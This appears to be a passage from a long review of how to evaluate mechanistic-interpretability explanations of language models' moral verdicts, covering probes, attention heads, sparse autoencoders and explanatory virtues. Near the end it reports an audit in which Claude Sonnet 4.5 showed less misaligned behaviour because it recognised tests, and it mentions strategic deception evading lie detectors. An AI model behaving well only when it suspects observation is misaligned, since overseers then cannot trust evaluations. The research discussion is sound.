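None of the tools improved its predictions about either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B, the two models studied. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. The descriptions usually included both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoders' descriptions included a causal claim in only 0.6% of cases.

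This is strong evidence against treating a readable description of hidden states as an explanation. It isn't evidence against explanations based on patching or steering. Karvonen and colleagues excluded those methods because intervening on the model would be too close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that plausible explanations are easy to produce. They told two older Claude models that a model had completed a rhyming couplet, and asked for possible causes. Planning the rhyme in advance was among the first three guesses in 8 of 10 attempts by Opus 4.1 and in all 10 by Opus 4.5. The training data for these models may have included Anthropic's earlier work on rhyme planning. Even so, a researcher who proposes planning still has to rule out improvisation.

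The predictors in both studies were language models, which are a poor substitute for people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved a strong model judge's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, a weak one's by about 31, and people's by only two. The people saw a smaller set of questions, so the figures are not directly comparable. But on that set, the model judge's predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) instructs a language model to answer as someone with a limited background in statistics, but a model given that instruction may still use an explanation more easily than a real person would.

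A better test for the medicine verdict would divide people into three groups, all of which would see the prompt and the verdict. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see the explanation, and the third would also see a false explanation that sounded equally plausible. Everyone would then predict the model's verdicts on altered versions of the case. The real explanation should improve accuracy more than the false one. If both raise confidence equally, people cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one by how convincing it seems.

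### Whether to drop the requirement

The main argument for not requiring that people understand the explanation is that an accurate one may be too complex for anyone to understand. If a verdict depends on 300 features and on how each pair interacts, the explanation has to include 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 interactions. A computer could use all of them to forecast verdicts and warn people about dangerous cases. People could check the forecasts without understanding how the computer made them.

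Ronge and colleagues make a related argument about safety. They think that reliably predicting and controlling a model's output should take priority over interpreting its internal parts, just as regulators approve drugs on evidence of their effects without requiring a complete account of how they work. This is a good argument about what to require before people rely on a model, but neither prediction nor control amounts to an explanation.

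A less drastic option is to change who has to understand the explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and places mechanistic interpretability in the second group. A proof in advanced mathematics is still a proof even though few people can follow it. Similarly, an explanation could be intelligible enough if specialists could work through it with software.

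The best argument for keeping the requirement that people understand the explanation is that they need to examine a model's reasons to assess its moral judgement. Suppose a computer correctly predicts that a model will excuse theft by one desperate parent but not by another. People still need to know whether the difference depends on the children's needs or on the parents' social class, so that they, and anyone the verdict has harmed, can object if it depends on class. They could not do this from a list of 44,850 interactions.

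This argument is weaker for creative writing, since readers can enjoy a poem without knowing how a model wrote it. But they might want to know whether the model copied a striking image from another poem, and an explanation that nobody can follow would not help them find out.

I think both arguments are right, but about different things. Intelligibility should be a condition only for explanations that people use to decide whether a model judges well, since an explanation can be faithful to a model without being intelligible. When the full account is too complex, researchers could give people a readable summary and measure how many of the full account's correct predictions it preserves. People would also need examples of the cases the summary gets wrong, because it could be right 95% of the time and still omit the influence of class.

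### Teaching people a machine's concepts

People may also be able to learn concepts they don't yet have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its hidden states for vectors associated with particular plans of play. They kept a vector only if it contained information absent from a comparable analysis of human games, and if another AI system could learn the corresponding concept well enough to use it in a task.

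Schut and colleagues then turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters became better at finding the moves it would choose in positions that illustrated the concepts. The study had only four players, so it is hard to know how far the result generalises, and people with less expertise might not have learned the concepts.

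The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without needing a name for each one. Schut and colleagues suggest that communicating a machine's concepts may require new language, but they avoided that need by relying on the players' ability to generalise. People can therefore use an explanation even when nobody can put it fully into words.

The same approach could work for a feature that affects moral verdicts. Researchers could give it an invented name, such as "flen", and show people stories in which it is strongly active and similar stories in which it is not. People who had learned the concept should be able to sort new stories and predict how the feature would affect the verdict. Unlike "compassion", an invented word would not suggest kindness or concern. But people might mentally translate it into a familiar word, so some of the new stories should show compassion without activating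 the feature, or activate it without showing compassion.

Chess players can also test whether a new idea helps them win, but moral concepts have no comparable test. Someone who had learned to recognise "flen" could predict the model's verdicts more accurately, but would still have to decide whether it was a good reason for those verdicts.

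## Terms from moral theory or features found in the model

Researchers can start with features found in the model and give an invented name, such as "flen", to any that match no familiar idea. They can also start with familiar ideas such as harm, loyalty or duty and look for them in the model. The two approaches lead to different explanations of the same verdict. An explanation based on familiar ideas might be that the model outputs "justified" for stealing medicine because its representation of care outweighs its representation of fairness. An explanation based on features might be that features 812 and 20,455 are active and together make "justified" more likely.

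### The case for each vocabulary

Someone who favours the terms of moral theory or moral psychology can argue as follows:

1. An explanation of moral judgement has to account for what makes it moral judgement, and not just a preference for one word over another.
2. Terms such as harm, duty and fairness capture what makes a judgement moral, and the number of a feature doesn't.
3. Therefore, an explanation of moral judgement has to use those terms.

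Someone who favours model-native features, which researchers find without starting from a human theory, can answer with a different argument:

1. A mechanistic explanation has to name things that exist in the model.
2. Philosophers and psychologists developed their terms to describe right action or human minds, and nothing guarantees that a model divides cases in the same way.
3. Therefore, an explanation in those terms may impose divisions that the model doesn't make, and researchers should start from the model's own features.

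These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the behaviour that needs explaining and the other concerns the parts that explain it. Whether a dish is spicy depends on how it tastes to people, but a chemist can explain the spiciness by capsaicin, a molecule the cook need not know about. Similarly, a researcher may need the word "moral" to identify the verdicts to be explained, but not to describe the mechanism. The argument for moral terms would rule out model-native features only if every part of the mechanism had to be moral by itself, which its premises don't require. The argument for model-native features shows only that moral terms might not fit the mechanism, and researchers can test whether they do.

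In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines form different concepts, and conclude that researchers need new words. One of their examples is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it. They also worry about confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new name would have reminded researchers that what the unit tracked probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

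They consider the objection that existing words are enough, because a long description can always replace a new word. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, English would have no "houseboat" or "courthouse". But the inconvenience of long descriptions doesn't show that familiar moral terms are wrong. Their premise that models' concepts differ from human ones is also less plausible for morality than for board games. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, whereas language models learn from text in which people accuse, excuse and praise one another. It would be unsurprising if language models had picked up some human moral categories.

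### The geometry of moral foundations

Researchers can check whether a moral theory's categories fit a model by comparing the directions for those categories in the model's hidden states. The directions for care, loyalty and sanctity should be nearly the same if the model represents all of morality as a single quantity, such as harm, and unrelated if it represents the categories entirely separately.

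Yu and colleagues tested their directions for five moral foundations on Reddit posts that people had labelled. For each post, they measured how far the model's hidden state lay along a foundation's direction, and compared posts about that foundation with a baseline of posts about social norms. The two groups were separable for all five foundations in all seven base models, but only weakly. In the median base model, a randomly chosen post about authority, the most separable foundation, scored higher than a randomly chosen baseline post 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For loyalty, the least separable, the figure was 56%. These figures overstate the separation because they come from the best layer among those where the difference had the expected sign. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the sign was wrong in 33% of layers on average.

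Yu and colleagues take their results as support for pluralism, the view that morality has several distinct dimensions, against theories that reduce it to harm. But a single direction for harm could separate all five foundations from social norms, so the distances between the foundations are better evidence for pluralism. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, while loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models. In 12 of them, sanctity was separate from the rest, and fairness was closer to authority than to care, although Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care.

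The models therefore seem to make roughly three divisions: care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority. That counts against a single dimension, but it doesn't match the theory's five categories or its two groups. Some of the distance may come from subject matter, since posts about purity tend to cover different topics from posts about bosses and rules.

Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions of his six probes, one for each foundation. The mean cosine between them was 0.26 at a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, where 1 would mean that they were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. If six directions all have about the same cosine *c* with one another, then

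share of their variation along a common direction = (1 + 5*c*) ÷ 6

This gives 38% for a cosine of 0.26, compared with 17% for unrelated directions. The foundations' directions therefore overlap somewhat, but most of each direction is distinct.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether any six categories would overlap this much by building probes in the same way for six non-moral properties, including tense, grammaticality and topic. Their mean cosine was only 0.013. When he instead compared six non-moral categories with the same 40 neutral sentences, the mean cosine rose to 0.53, because every direction then contained the difference from those sentences. His moral probes avoid this problem because each moral sentence has its own neutral partner. The main directions used by Yu and colleagues all subtract the same average for social conventions, so any similarity between those directions would be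 partly artificial.

The shared component may still reflect emotion rather than morality. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run a control with equally emotional sentences unrelated to morality.

He found no evidence of the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations, but his test could not have provided statistically significant evidence for it. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the theory's division had fitted best, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 10%, above the usual 5% threshold. The theory's division never ranked higher than fourth. At the middle layer, the average cosine was 0.265 within the theory's groups and 0.26 between them. The most common pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. Yu and colleagues did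 not find the theory's two groups either, but their results differed from his in that care and sanctity were the two foundations that stood apart.

Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the hidden states for moral sentences in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, without using the foundation labels. The clusters matched the foundations with a score of at most 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The hidden states contain information about the foundations, but they differ mainly in other ways.

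Probes find whatever distinction their labels define. A probe trained to distinguish thefts from insults would probably succeed too, but that would not show that the model has a moral foundation for theft. The geometry supports the modest claim that the theory's terms describe information that models hold. It gives little reason to think that models reach verdicts by sorting cases into those categories, and the steering experiments on moral foundations did not test for specificity.

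### Three readings of a moral component

Liga and colleagues asked whether the parts of a model that change its moral verdicts have anything to do with morality in particular. They compared three readings of such a part:

| Reading | What the part responds to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Whether the case is a moral matter | It plays a larger role in moral judgements than in others, with or without the word "morally" |
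| Any normative judgement | Whether the case calls for judging conduct by some standard | It plays an equal role in judgements of morality, manners, prudence and so on, with or without the word |
| Cue word | The word "morally" | It plays an equal role in every prompt that contains the word, and hardly any role in prompts without it |

Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Elliot Turiel treated morality as its own domain, distinct from convention, while Jonathan Haidt and others treated moral judgement as one use of a general capacity for evaluation.

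The study covered 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, Liga and colleagues first used activation patching to find the ten attention heads whose effects on the answer differed most between moral and neutral pairs of prompts. They then tested those heads on 227 new minimal pairs:

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
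| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain or after severe drought |

Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 candidate pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed on which version was better and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. The researchers wrote down how they would interpret each possible result before running any model on the new pairs.

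Each pair appeared in one prompt that ended in "is morally" and another that ended in "is". Two example sentences came first, so that the model would expect a judgement of good or bad in either case. For each pair, the researchers calculated

share of a head = size of its effect ÷ total size of the effects of all heads

and then compared the ten heads' average share across the two kinds of judgement:

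ratio = share on moral pairs ÷ share on other normative pairs

The ratio was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) with the word "morally" and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) without it. Both intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the range in which Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference as too small to matter. These heads therefore don't respond to moral content in particular. They also don't depend on the word "morally", because without it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

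The heads seem to help with evaluation in general, especially where people are concerned, so even the reading that they serve any normative judgement is too narrow. They had about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive pairs about things. To find out why, the researchers wrote 58 more descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. These pairs don't involve judging anyone's conduct, but without the word "morally" the heads had the same share of the effect on them as on the normative pairs.

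The heads still matter for moral verdicts. Liga and colleagues tested this on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark written by other researchers. Half described acceptable acts, such as training a large dog to shake hands, and half described unacceptable ones. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the model's scores for the two groups by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

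The heads can have an equal share and still handle cases differently. Using the output of the ten heads, a classifier identified which of the five standards applied with 83% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The output of ten random heads was just as informative, so this information is widespread. An explanation of a moral verdict might therefore combine a general mechanism for evaluation with information about the particular case. Moral terms could describe that information even if they don't describe the mechanism.

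### Features that follow a word

The results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were different. Liga and colleagues used 14 SAEs from seven of the models and selected the features that separated moral from neutral prompts. Most of these features responded to the last word of the prompt. In every SAE, the features were at least 70% as active on phrases that make little sense, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", as on moral ones. Removing the word "morally" reduced their activity on moral pairs to between 1% and 33% of its previous level. They responded to "ethically" about four-fifths as strongly as to "morally", and to "socially" about half as strongly. When "Morally speaking" came at the start of the sentence, they were hardly more active than with no cue.

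*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes the same risk for features that supposedly represent reasoning. If certain words are common in reasoning and rare elsewhere, a feature that detects those words will separate reasoning from other text. Steering with the feature may then make the model write those words, which can make the output look more reflective. This would seem to confirm the label even though the feature only detects words. The paper doesn't rule out that some features respond to both the words and the reasoning.

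Liga and colleagues found a small effect specific to moral pairs. In 4 of the 10 SAEs they tested this way, removing features that distinguished moral from other normative pairs weakened moral preferences by 5% to 10% when the cue word was absent, and weakened other preferences less. Removing selected neurons had a similar effect in four Llama models. Removing the direction for moral words also had a small effect.

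The researchers tested what these neurons respond to using 23 pairs of "twins", which differ only in who bears the consequences. One pair contrasts driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which is a moral matter, with driving off without fastening your own, which is mainly a matter of prudence. Removing the neurons weakened both judgements about equally, so the neurons seem to respond to the danger more than to its moral significance. However, in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt format, the models judged harm to others more severely than the same harm to oneself, and no combination showed the reverse. The parts of the models that the researchers had identified explain little of this difference.

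### How to compare components fairly

Three choices in the design of such a study can make ordinary components look moral.

The first choice is whether to compare heads' raw effects or their shares of the total effect. Suppose the effects of all heads add up to 0.30 on a moral pair and 0.10 on a neutral pair. A head with effects of 0.06 and 0.02 looks three times as important for morality, although its share is 20% in both cases. Something similar happened in Llama 3.2 1B, where 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger raw effects on moral pairs. Because most heads pass this test, passing it is weak evidence that a head is specific to morality.

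Another choice is the wording around the examples, which Liga and colleagues call the frame. In their early search, many more features separated moral from neutral prompts than separated moral from other normative prompts. These features were responding to the frame rather than to norms. The moral and normative prompts all ended in "is morally", and the neutral ones did not. When the researchers swapped the endings in Llama 3.2 1B, the features' average activity on neutral prompts rose from 0.001 to 0.096. On moral prompts, it fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally".

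Heads selected for having the largest shares on some moral pairs will look specialised for morality on those same pairs, partly by chance. Liga and colleagues therefore selected heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, and did the same with the normative pairs for comparison. With the cue word, heads selected on moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on held-out moral pairs as on normative ones. The corresponding ratio for heads selected on normative pairs was almost the same, at 1.01. Without the cue, the ratio was 0.99 for heads selected on moral pairs and 1.12 for those selected on normative pairs. Researchers who selected and tested only moral heads could have mistaken a small advantage for evidence of a moral circuit.

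The study by Liga and colleagues also has limits. The ten heads account for only part of the models' preferences, and nobody knows exactly what the heads compute. Most of the prompts were short English phrases, and the models answered with words such as "good" or "wrong". When the models chose between options A and B instead, removing the heads had a larger effect than removing any random set in only six or seven of the 14 models. The chat models received plain text rather than a conversation, so the results may not apply to the moral advice that a chatbot gives. Many of the follow-up tests, including those with twins and with the ETHICS scenarios, were exploratory.

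The findings about features have a more serious weakness, which concerns how well the SAEs reconstruct the difference between the two versions of a pair:

capture = 1 − (squared error in the reconstructed difference ÷ squared length of the real difference)

A perfect SAE would score 1, and one that treated the two versions as identical would score 0. With the cue word, the average was below zero in 13 of the 14 SAEs and 0.38 in the other. Without the cue word, it was between 0.10 and 0.49. The SAEs reconstructed each prompt fairly well, but the two versions are so similar that even small errors can be larger than the difference between them. A model may therefore represent moral content that the SAEs miss, and the finding that features follow the cue word describes the SAEs better than it describes the models.

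### Whether features belong to the model

Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn largely different features. This is a problem for advocates of model-native features, who assume that an SAE reveals divisions the model itself makes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in what activates them and in what they add to the reconstruction. For a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the hidden states, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

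Features that were not shared between the two SAEs often had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A clear label therefore does not guarantee that a feature would appear again if someone retrained the SAE.

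Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the model's own features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a full version trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B reconstructed the hidden states almost as well as the full version, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the features of SAEs trained on less data converge to those of the full version as the amount of data grows. One condition is that only one set of features achieves the best training score. If several sets do equally well, more data won't show which of them is the model's own.

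Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, though many appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The higher figure doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs tend to share more features when they are smaller or trained on smaller models. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a less strict test, which ignored what activates a feature.

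Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features were more likely to mention fragments of words (39%, against 11% for stable ones). Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, together they covered much the same region of the hidden states each time. Different sets of features can therefore be valid descriptions of the same region, but it would be a mistake to treat the unstable features from one run as divisions in the model itself.

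None of these studies looked specifically at moral features. A feature labelled "cruelty" might be stable, or it might be one of many ways to divide a region concerned with suffering. To find out, researchers should train several SAEs and check whether the feature reappears before they call it one of the model's own categories.

Even a stable feature needs a description, which comes from people or from a language model trained on human text. Human theory can also enter earlier, when researchers choose which features to describe. Yu and colleagues selected SAE features by how closely they matched the directions for moral foundations, then asked GPT-5.1 to describe the texts that activated them. The prompt defined the five foundations but told GPT-5.1 to describe the pattern neutrally first and to use a foundation only if the evidence was strong. Some descriptions made finer distinctions than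 the theory, such as dividing care into physical suffering and emotional distress. But a search that starts from moral foundations can't show that researchers would have found those foundations by studying the model without the theory.

Even an invented name doesn't remove human judgement altogether, because somebody has to choose the examples that teach it.

### Theories as rival hypotheses

Researchers can treat each theory as a source of hypotheses and use the model's responses to decide between them, instead of choosing a vocabulary in advance. Liga and colleagues did this for the dispute between Turiel and Haidt by looking for cases in which the two views lead to different predictions.

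Suppose a researcher has found a part of a model that raises approval of stealing medicine for a dying child. It might respond to the need of the person helped, to total well-being, or just to the word "dying". These descriptions agree about the original prompt, so she needs others:

| New prompt | Need of the person helped | Total well-being | The word "dying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing medicine for ten dying children | Similar effect | Larger effect | Similar effect |
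| Stealing medicine for a child who will not live without it | Similar effect | Similar effect | Little or no effect |
| Stealing medicine from one dying child for another | Similar effect | Much smaller effect | Similar effect |

She would patch the part on each prompt and compare its share of the total effect with these predictions. Other people should check that the prompts differ as intended, and she should test several wordings of each. If the part passes every test for total well-being, she has a reason to describe it in utilitarian terms, but not to call the whole model utilitarian. The interchangeable vectors for rival moral theories showed that a label means little until researchers have compared it with its closest alternatives.

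SAEs can help researchers find hypotheses that nobody had considered. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that SAEs have done poorly at tasks where the concept is known in advance. In one evaluation of 113 classification tasks, a classifier using SAE features did no better than one using the hidden states directly. SAEs have done better when researchers wanted to find out which concept matters. Peng and colleagues cite Anthropic's discovery of the "rabbit" features in the carrot couplet as one success. The concept was familiar, but the researchers had not known that the model would represent it so early. By this reasoning, a researcher who wants to measure harm should train a probe for it, while one who doesn't know why a model excuses one theft and condemns another could start with an SAE, then test the resulting hypotheses on new cases.

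A weakness of this approach is that every hypothesis on the list may be wrong. Liga and colleagues began with three readings, none of which mentioned raffles. They discovered that "normative judgement" was too narrow only because they wrote extra pairs to explain a leftover difference. A researcher should therefore report both which hypothesis did best and how much of the effect it fails to predict.

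The best description may also vary from model to model. Liga and colleagues found much the same organisation in all 14 of their models, but the geometry of moral foundations varies more between models. Yu and colleagues found that chat training made care much easier to separate from social norms in Llama 3.1 8B, but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B. A theory's terms could therefore fit one model well and another badly, even if both models give the same verdict on stealing medicine.

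## When the standards disagree

An explanation can meet one standard and fail another, or be easy to understand and false:

| Meets | Fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Control | Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states at the line break reveal the coming rhyme, but replacing them hardly ever changes it |
| Control | Specificity | Shi's direction for questions about consequences also raises approval on questions about rules |
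| Short description | Prediction | "Wrong if the story contains the word 'stole'" fits a set of stories about theft but fails on "she stole a glance at him" |
| Prediction | Short description | The complete record of a network's arithmetic gives every verdict but takes billions of bits |
| Intelligibility | Faithfulness | GPT-5.2's explanation that it avoids intervening is easy to follow, but the model swerved when the men and women changed places |
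| Prediction and control | Intelligibility | An invented account that relies on 300 interacting features, none of which anyone can describe |

Such a failure may refute an explanation or show only that it is overstated. The Llama result in *Where's the Plan?* is evidence only against the claim that the model uses the rhyme information at the line break.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that even a causally confirmed mechanism may not give reliable control, partly because other parts of the network can compensate for a change (the hydra effect).

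### The explanatory virtues framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between explanations in two stages. An explanation must first be valid, which means that it meets all four of their conditions (model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable). Researchers then compare the valid explanations by their virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The main ones are:

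- accuracy: how probable the explanation makes the data used to build it
- fruitfulness: how probable it makes new data
- precision: how narrowly its predictions concentrate on particular outcomes
- unification: how well it connects observations that would otherwise look unrelated
- simplicity: how few bits, entities or lines of program it needs
- being hard to vary: how little room it leaves for convenient adjustments
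- lawfulness: whether it appeals to general principles about neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

If complexity is the length of the explanation in bits, this is the negative of the total length of a two-part code. An explanation is then hard to vary when no small edit, such as an extra clause for parents who steal, would reduce that total length. The complete record of a network's arithmetic is valid, accurate and precise, but it lacks the three most important virtues. For example, it isn't hard to vary, because slightly changing a single weight usually doesn't affect the model's performance.

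The four standards fit this framework to different degrees. Prediction on new cases is fruitfulness, and short description is one form of simplicity. The requirement that an explanation be causal-mechanistic partly covers control, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count usefulness on a later task as a kind of fruitfulness, but neither guarantees specificity. Intelligibility is not on the list of virtues, which makes sense because being easy to follow doesn't make an explanation more likely to be true.

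The framework doesn't always identify a single best explanation. Virtues can conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow researchers to weigh them differently for different uses. Simplicity can't always break a tie either, as the "exclusive or" network showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point.

### Two rival explanations

Suppose two research teams explain one model's verdicts on stories about theft. The first team's explanation, the need account, is that the model approves when ten attention heads carry a stronger signal of the thief's need than of the owner's loss. Stating this account takes 150 bits if the reader already understands need and loss. The second team's explanation, the feature account, predicts the verdict from 25 unnamed features and their weights. Each feature takes 17 bits to identify in a set of 131,072, and its weight takes another 7,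 so the account takes 25 × 24 = 600 bits.

The teams test both accounts on 1,000 new stories, of which the model judges 800 "wrong". They also set a minimum for each standard in advance. The numbers in brackets convert each result to a common scale, on which 1 is perfect:

| Test | Need account | Feature account | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts predicted correctly | 90% (0.50) | 95% (0.75) | 85%, the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the text |
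| Effect of patching on verdicts about lying, as a share of its effect on verdicts about theft | 50% (0.50) | 20% (0.80) | No more than 25% |
| Bits for the account and its exceptions | 614 (0.14) | 882 (−0.23) | Under 717, the length for "always wrong" |
| People's forecasts with the account, compared with 80% without it | 88% (0.40) | 82% (0.10) | 85% |

The prediction score is the fraction of the possible improvement over "always wrong" that an account achieves, which for the need account is (90 − 80) ÷ (100 − 80) = 0.50. The score for people's forecasts is the normalized gain. The specificity score is 1 minus the share in the table, and the length score is the fraction of the 717 bits that the account saves.

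If an explanation has to meet every standard, both accounts fail. The need account isn't specific enough, and the feature account is too long and helps people too little. This rule prevents a good result on one test from hiding a bad result on another, but it may reject every available explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note a similar problem with circuits. A circuit should behave like the model, include every relevant part and leave out everything else, but it can't always do all three.

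The need account has the higher total score, 1.54 to the feature account's 1.42. But counting prediction and specificity twice reverses the result, to 2.54 against 2.97. Collecting more verdicts can also reverse it, even if neither account changes. With 10,000 stories and the same error rates, the need account would use 33% fewer bits than "always wrong" and the feature account 52% fewer. The totals would then be 1.73 and 2.17.

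A third rule is to rank the standards and use each one only to break ties on those above it. If specificity comes first, the feature account wins on that standard alone. Researchers then don't need a common scale, but a tiny advantage on the first standard outweighs any advantage on the others, unless they decide in advance which differences are too small to matter.

If the choice between the accounts depends on purpose, it will differ between users. Staff who review the model's advice and need to anticipate its verdicts should prefer the need account. An engineer who wants to change verdicts about theft without changing those about lying should prefer the feature account.

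The most sensible way to choose between these accounts is by purpose, but a purpose shouldn't excuse a false claim. If the first team claims that its ten heads are specific to theft, the large effect on lying is evidence against that claim, whatever the account is used for. The team could instead claim that the heads compare need with loss in moral verdicts generally, and test this on new kinds of cases. Researchers should require evidence for every claim in an explanation, and use its purpose to decide how much its length, readability and remaining errors matter.

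### Usefulness as the test

Some researchers go further and judge interpretability work mainly by how useful it is on a task. The best-known statement of this view is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025. In it, the company's interpretability team says it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now focuses on specific safety problems and measures progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

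Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that researchers can do useful work with a very incomplete understanding of a model, and that even attempts at complete reverse-engineering should be judged by how useful they are on tasks.

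The example also shows that success on a task can be hard to interpret. The vector might have caused some of the bad behaviour as a side effect, rather than revealing what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling this out is a core difficulty. It also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy, because a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Yuan and colleagues' main measure, which moral framework a model names, has a similar weakness.

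Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) defend a milder version in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want researchers to evaluate interpretability work by whether it leads to decisions people would not otherwise have made, though they don't require every project to have an immediate use. They also want interpretability methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning, which may work better, as well as with each other. Steering towards a moral framework would often fail this comparison, since Xu and Sun found that a sentence in the prompt worked far better. But Orgad and colleagues keep faithfulness and specificity among their criteria, so they don't treat usefulness as a substitute for either.

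The philosophical version of this view goes back to the pragmatists William James and John Dewey. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes it as the view that two theories are equivalent for practical purposes if they lead to the same predictions and interventions. The paper warns that without discipline, pragmatism can become an excuse for claiming success on easy tasks while avoiding harder questions about new cases.

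The main reply to the pragmatic view is that a mistaken account can be useful. In the nineteenth century, many reformers supported building sewers because they believed that foul air caused cholera. The sewers did reduce cholera, but by keeping sewage out of drinking water. The theory was useful for that decision, but it would have been dangerous to anyone choosing between two wells by smell. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) similarly argues that controlling a network's behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. To identify the mechanism, researchers need independent evidence, such as a test on a network compiled from a known program.

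*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, gives a practical reason to care about the difference. If a fix works for unknown reasons, nobody can tell when it will stop working, as when someone repairs software by changing settings at random. The essay argues for finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It reports circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for simple behaviours. A well-known 2022 circuit for a behaviour of similar complexity needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. But the smaller circuits come from models trained to be easier to interpret, and the essay acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests.

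One commenter on the essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind. If the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, the commenter sees little difference between that aim and the pragmatic view.

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) uses the story of Venetian glassmaking to reply to the pragmatic view. As Orgad and colleagues summarise it, Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. This is a good argument for funding work without an obvious application, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a finished explanation is correct.

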